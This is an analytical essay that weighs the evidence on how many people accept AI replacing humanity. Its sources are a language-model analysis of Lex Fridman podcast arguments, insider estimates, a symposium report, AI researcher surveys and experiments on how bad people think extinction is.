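To find out how often people retreat from the benevolence claim to successionism, researchers would need to record many people's views before and after that claim is challenged, which no one appears to have done. The available numbers come from a count of arguments on a podcast, a few insiders' estimates, surveys about the risk of extinction, and experiments on how bad people think extinction would be. They are some evidence of how many people hold each view, but very little evidence of how many have moved from one to the other.

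### Arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast

The largest count covers episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the guests' arguments about AI, in four steps:

1. Models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and its effects on people, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation.
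2. Two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, separately listed the guest's conclusions and the premises supporting them. An OpenAI model compared the two lists and wrote the final version.
3. The models sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and value judgements. They also supplied premises that the guest had left unstated but that the argument needed.
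4. They labelled each conclusion by topic, and as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.

Koçak and colleagues call the argument that supports a conclusion a chain. In one chain, the AI researcher Yann LeCun concludes that people can manage catastrophic risks from AI. One of his premises is a forecast that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them. Another is the causal claim that the assistant will block manipulation the way a spam filter blocks junk mail.

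Two doctoral students checked the chains from thirty of the summaries. One or both had reservations about 11 of the 109 chains in the November 2025 version. They accepted 196 of the 200 chains in the June 2026 version without reservation and found nothing invented. This is good evidence that the models can turn a summary into a chain. But the students didn't check whether the summaries matched what the guests had said. They also used the same thirty summaries both times, and a fresh set would have been a harder test.

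The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. One guest could supply several conclusions, so these counts don't show how many guests held each view. Fridman also chose his guests, so they aren't a random sample of AI researchers or any other group.

### How many guests made the benevolence claim?

Koçak and colleagues grouped the optimistic chains by the mechanism that was supposed to keep us safe. The group closest to the benevolence claim contains four chains, each from a different speaker. These speakers argued that real intelligence involves weighing many goals, and that a machine clever enough to destroy the world would also be clever enough to reason about ethics and human values. Müller and Cannon made a similar argument about the Go program that thinks beyond the board. The conclusion is slightly weaker than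 the benevolence claim, because an AI could have no catastrophic goals and still do nothing for us.

A broader count would include three chains in which advanced AIs protect or spare humans because they find us interesting or lose interest in us. It could also include one based on the claim that it is contradictory to imagine an AI smart enough to cure cancer but too stupid to see that we didn't mean for it to kill the patients, which would bring the total to eight. The whole optimistic catalogue has 101 entries, counting a chain once for each mechanism it appears under, so the benevolence claim and its near relatives make up 4 to 8 percent.

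Other reasons for optimism were more common. In ten chains, the reason was that superintelligence isn't coming soon, and in eight it was that the danger lies in people misusing AI rather than in AI acting on its own. In six, it was that AI will lack the drive to dominate, because evolution gave that drive to us and nobody needs to build it into a machine.

The exact counts are uncertain. Both of the models that did the grouping supported only about 74 percent of the mechanisms in the final catalogue for existential risk, so another run might find three or six chains instead of four. But it would probably still show that most optimists on the podcast weren't relying on AI's kindness, so few of them had reason to fall back on successionism if that kindness was doubted, though they may have retreated from other claims.

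### Protector or successor?

Twenty optimistic chains fall under a theme that Koçak and colleagues describe as a question about whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. This is not a count of twenty successionist arguments. The table shows the content of the chains.

| Argument | Chains | Speakers | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves other threats, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases | 6 | 5 | They are more likely to survive |
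| AI carries Earth's life to other planets | 4 | 4 | Biological humans may die, but their legacy continues |
| Civilisations grow stronger by surviving threats of their own making | 3 | 2 | They survive and expand |
| A future of people, machines or hybrids isn't inherently threatening | 3 | 3 | They may evolve together with machines |
| AI helps to send copies of life into space | 2 | 2 | Their knowledge and DNA may outlast them |
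| AI continues life's struggle against entropy | 1 | 1 | They may join something larger |
| AIs that aim to have many descendants will care about the distant future | 1 | 1 | Not stated |

In ten of the twenty chains, humans survive or live alongside AI. Another nine allow for a future without biological humans and describe something hopeful in it, but seeing hope in that future isn't the same as accepting it. Someone who writes a will wants something of theirs to continue after death, but may still very much want to live.

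The chain nearest to successionism is in a different part of the catalogue. One speaker argued that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because the AI would probably act for some higher purpose and carry on doing something interesting, whereas a disease might leave Earth without enough time to produce anything more meaningful. Someone could accept this comparison without approving of extinction by AI. The argument also depends on a prediction that the AI will have interesting goals, as Lumpenspace's did.

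Predictions that AI will succeed us appear more often among the pessimists. In seven of their chains, six speakers predict that AI will make humans obsolete and take over the dominant role on Earth. In two more, the prediction is that machines will outlast biological humans over cosmic time, which a speaker could predict calmly or even gladly. Koçak and colleagues say they grouped chains by mechanism and not by how the speaker evaluated the outcome, so their catalogue shows whether speakers think AI will replace us but was not designed to show whether they mind.

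### Do guests disagree about values?

Koçak and colleagues also paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, leaving out 40 pairs in which both came from the same person. The models classified the two conclusions as inconsistent with each other in 7,526 of the remaining 9,182 pairs. The researchers then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

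On average, 40.1 percent of a pair's root disagreements were about causes, 25.7 percent about forecasts, 19.0 percent about current facts, 11.1 percent about values and 4.0 percent about definitions. Value judgements made up 16.6 percent of the premises, so values accounted for a smaller share of the disagreements than of what the speakers said.

This is some evidence against the idea that optimists about AI secretly don't care whether humans survive. The method can detect disputes about values. In arguments about AI and human relationships, where people disagree about whether a chatbot's company is worth having, values accounted for 29.6 percent of the root disagreements. Koçak and colleagues add that in a separate project, experts with opposing views who worked through their differences for months also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

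But the 11.1 percent figure is a poor measure of how common successionism is. The study compares optimists only with pessimists, so it misses any disagreement between an optimist who expects AI to protect us and one who would be happy for it to replace us. Each optimistic conclusion also appears in only about 1 percent of the pairs, so one or two committed successionists would hardly change the average.

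Guests may also fail to say whether human extinction would be bad, which is the value that matters most here. Most people never state the premise that it would be, and successionism is unusual because it rejects that premise. Speakers left 42.5 percent of the value judgements in the full set of arguments unstated, so the models had to supply them. When a guest hasn't given a view on extinction, a model is likely to fill in the ordinary one. Koçak and colleagues write that LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. That is very probably true, but neither man's chain, even in full, contains a premise about whether extinction would be bad.

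Guillaume Verdon appears once in the study's appendix, in a comparison with Nick Bostrom. One of their disagreements was about whether estimates of the risk justify taking action, which fits Verdon's interview with Fridman, in which he refused to give a probability of extinction. The models had labelled this disagreement "epistemic", which wasn't a permitted type, and Koçak and colleagues reclassified it as a disagreement about values. A "value" disagreement in this study therefore needn't concern the value of human survival.

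The catalogue gives the number of speakers who used each argument but doesn't name them, so it doesn't show whether anyone who said that real intelligence rules out catastrophic goals also said that our replacement would be fine. At most four people could have said both. Even if all four did, the study couldn't show that they changed position, because the three-part test requires a challenge between the two statements and the study used summaries that leave out Fridman's questions and objections.

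### Insiders' estimates

The estimate most directly about accelerationists comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote in December 2023 that perhaps 15 percent of people willing to put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles share Verdon's position. His post doesn't give the wording of the question or the number of people who answered.

The position, as Mowshowitz described it, combines a prediction that everyone will probably die with a judgement that this would be good. Someone who thought AI would be a fine successor but was unlikely to kill anybody would agree with the value judgement but reject the prediction, so whether they were counted in the 15 percent would depend on how the question was worded.

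If 100 supporters had answered, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 23 percent, allowing only for chance. With 1,000, the range would shrink to about 13 to 17 percent. Neither range accounts for who chose to answer or how many were joking. Joking is a serious problem here because the movement's founder says he was playing a character.

The 15 percent estimate suggests that in late 2023 the extreme view was a minority position even among people who advertised their accelerationism. It doesn't show whether those who held the view did so before they joined the movement, or whether any of them had once expected AI to be kind.

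Andrew Critch recalled that more than 5 percent of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction risk argued that human extinction from AI would be morally okay, and that about another 5 percent argued that it would be good, for a total of roughly one in ten. His estimate is useful because it separates people who don't mind replacement from those who want it, while most other sources merge the two.

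Critch works on AI safety and has discussed extinction with many people in the field, so his impression deserves some weight. But it is a recollection, not a survey, and he didn't say how many people he had talked to. People are more likely to remember a colleague who defended the end of humanity than one who expressed a common view. Professionals who seek out conversations about extinction may also have stronger opinions than those who avoid them, and people sometimes argue for a position just to test it.

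One person arguing about it online also applied the estimate too broadly, referring to "the 5-10% of people in AI development" who find it acceptable for AI to supplant us. Critch was describing the people he had talked to about one subject, a much smaller and less typical group.

Critch has also made a forecast, separate from his recollection. In his 2024 essay on healthtech, he expected between 1 and 10 percent of humans to tolerate an economy that gradually stops serving people, and to gain power by doing so until AI replaces them too. He puts an additional 50 percent chance on this process causing human extinction. That is his probability that a willing minority will cause extinction, not the share of people who are willing. By his argument, even a small minority that accepts replacement could matter if it runs the companies that everyone else depends on.

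Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier as telling the *Wall Street Journal* that few people believe humans should get out of AI's way, but that those who do "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Lanier has worked in the technology industry for decades, but he offered no number, and he would have reason to worry whether the group made up 1 percent of AI researchers or 10 percent.

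Averaging these estimates would be a mistake because they cover different groups. Mowshowitz was describing people with a label in their profiles, Critch was describing people he had spoken to, and Lanier was describing an unspecified group of insiders. All three described people who held the view, and none tried to say what those people had believed before.

### The New York symposium

The best description of successionists as a group comes from Daniel Faggella's September 2025 symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, which Sigal Samuel wrote about for Vox in May 2026. Faggella told the audience that humanity carries the flame of consciousness like a torch but might not be its best carrier. If AI could spread the flame further and have experiences better than any we can imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly.

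Samuel reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, along with people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. She concludes that successionism isn't a fringe view and is becoming highly influential.

The people she spoke to held different views, and some didn't call themselves successionists. The group included transhumanists, who wanted to keep some version of humanity going, and posthumanists, who wanted descendants that leave humanity behind. A biologist hoped that people would merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution and ours, and he accepted that only a select group of humans would survive. The AI company researcher went further and accepted human extinction.

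Attendance at this event can't show what share of people hold the view. Faggella invited the guests, and people who like the idea of a worthy successor had more reason to come. Attending didn't imply agreement, as the presence of Brad Carson and Samuel herself shows. The article also doesn't give the number of guests from each laboratory.

Even a full guest list wouldn't show how common the view is among employees of AI companies. Suppose that thirty of them had attended, that all thirty accepted human extinction, and that their companies employed 10,000 people in total. The share who accept it would then be at least 0.3 percent, but it could be thirty times higher, because the list would leave out employees who hold the view but did not attend.

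When Carson said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella joked that no other audience in America was likely to be mostly against him. The joke works only if nearly everyone elsewhere would side with Carson, so it gives a rough indication of how unusual the audience was. That is compatible with Samuel's conclusion about influence, since a view can be rare in the country and fairly common among people with power over AI. Her article is good evidence that some people at leading laboratories hold the view and are comfortable saying so to each other. That evening the guests described what they believed, but not how they had come to believe it.

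### Why surveys of AI researchers don't settle it

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers from six leading venues in the field. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the respondents gave at least a 5 percent probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

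A probability of extinction is a forecast, so a person's answer, high or low, doesn't indicate whether they find extinction acceptable. Someone who dreads extinction and someone who would welcome it can both answer 5 percent, and they probably should if they have read the same evidence.

The question also combines outcomes that a successionist would want to separate. If humans lost control of the future but lived on comfortably, that could count as severe disempowerment without being extinction. People who work on existential risk also interpret "disempowerment" differently. In another survey, one of them didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. So two people could expect the same future and give very different numbers because one of them regarded the successors as ours.

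The AI Impacts survey contains one possible clue about acceptance. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who completed the survey answered one of several versions of a question about extinction or disempowerment, as well as a question about the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer to both questions was 5 percent, except on one version of the first, where it was 10 percent.

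The second kind of question describes extinction as extremely bad. A researcher who thought replacement by AI was likely and good would have to ignore that label or give a low answer. Someone who gave extinction a 40 percent chance but extremely bad outcomes a 2 percent chance might therefore be a successionist, but might also have been careless or have had in mind a permanent but pleasant disempowerment. An analyst could use the individual answers to find people worth interviewing, but couldn't count successionists that way. The similar medians don't show how many there are either, because a small minority with unusual values would barely affect them.

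RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports the concerns of nearly 4,000 AI researchers. Most were preoccupied with everyday problems in how people use AI, not with apocalyptic scenarios. They may think extinction is improbable, think nothing they do will affect it, or not mind it. Improbability is by far the most plausible explanation for most of them. But a successionist would also leave human extinction off a list of worries, so the survey can't identify successionists.

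No large poll of AI researchers, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have asked whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. To measure acceptance, a poll would have to describe several outcomes and ask people to judge each one, because a conditional successionist would answer differently about a conscious, peaceful successor than about an unfeeling one that had killed everybody. It would also have to promise anonymity, given that the New York guests were unwilling to be quoted by name.

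### How bad do people think extinction is?

Psychologists have asked members of the public to judge human extinction, though not replacement by AI. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) reported experiments with 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and from British students. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody agrees that the last is the worst, but Parfit asked which difference in badness is greater, the one between peace and 99 percent dying or the one between 99 percent and everyone dying.

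Parfit compared two steps: from peace to a war that kills 99 percent of people, and from that war to one that kills everyone. He thought the second step was much bigger, because it also destroys everything humanity might have gone on to achieve. Schubert and colleagues replaced the 99 percent war with a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they judged the second step to be bigger. In their main experiment, they randomly assigned participants to different versions of the scenario.

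| Version | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills 80 or 100 percent of humans | about 23% |
| A catastrophe kills 80 or 100 percent of zebras | about 44% |
| A catastrophe sterilises 80 or 100 percent of humans, killing nobody | about 47% |
| The first version, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | about 50% |
| The first version, but humanity will have a wonderful future if it survives | about 77% |

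The other 77 percent also thought extinction was the worst outcome, since the measure includes only participants who had ranked it that way. Participants also thought that people should prevent it. The 77 percent saw the first step as the greater loss because it kills billions of people, more than the second does. In the sterilisation version, where nobody dies, twice as many participants saw the end of the species as the greater loss.

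These results partly support Matthew Barnett, who doubted that ordinary people care much about the species apart from the people in it. In the basic version, most participants focused on the individuals who die. This doesn't help defend an AI that kills everyone, because the deaths are what people object to most. It would better support Derek Shiller's proposal for gradual replacement, which involves no killing. However, about half of the participants in the sterilisation version thought that sterilising the last fifth of humanity was worse than sterilising the first four fifths. Shiller's proposal, unlike that version, is voluntary and leaves successors.

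The version with a wonderful future is the most relevant to successionism. Participants cared much more about extinction when they knew it would prevent something excellent. A successionist could take this as a sign that people value a good future, whoever lives in it. An opponent could reply that participants were imagining a good future for humans. The results fit both readings, because in every version extinction leaves nobody behind. The experiments measured how people compare disasters, not whether they would accept a successor, and included no attempt to change anyone's mind about AI.

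### What it would take to measure a shift

Researchers could adapt these experiments by adding an outcome in which humans die out and AIs continue. They could vary whether the AIs are conscious to estimate how many people are conditional successionists. To test for the fallback, they would first have to find people who believe the benevolence claim. They could then ask one group about replacement before challenging that belief and another group afterwards. Each group would need enough people to estimate a rate.

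The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect. If 10 percent of believers accepted replacement before the challenge and 20 percent after it, researchers would need about 200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If acceptance rose only from 5 to 10 percent, they would need about 435 in each group.

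Finding participants would be harder than testing them. If believers make up the same share of AI researchers as their arguments do of the optimistic arguments on the Fridman podcast, at most about 8 percent of AI researchers would qualify. To find 400 believers, the experimenters would then have to question at least about 5,000 AI researchers, nearly twice as many people as took part in the AI Impacts survey.
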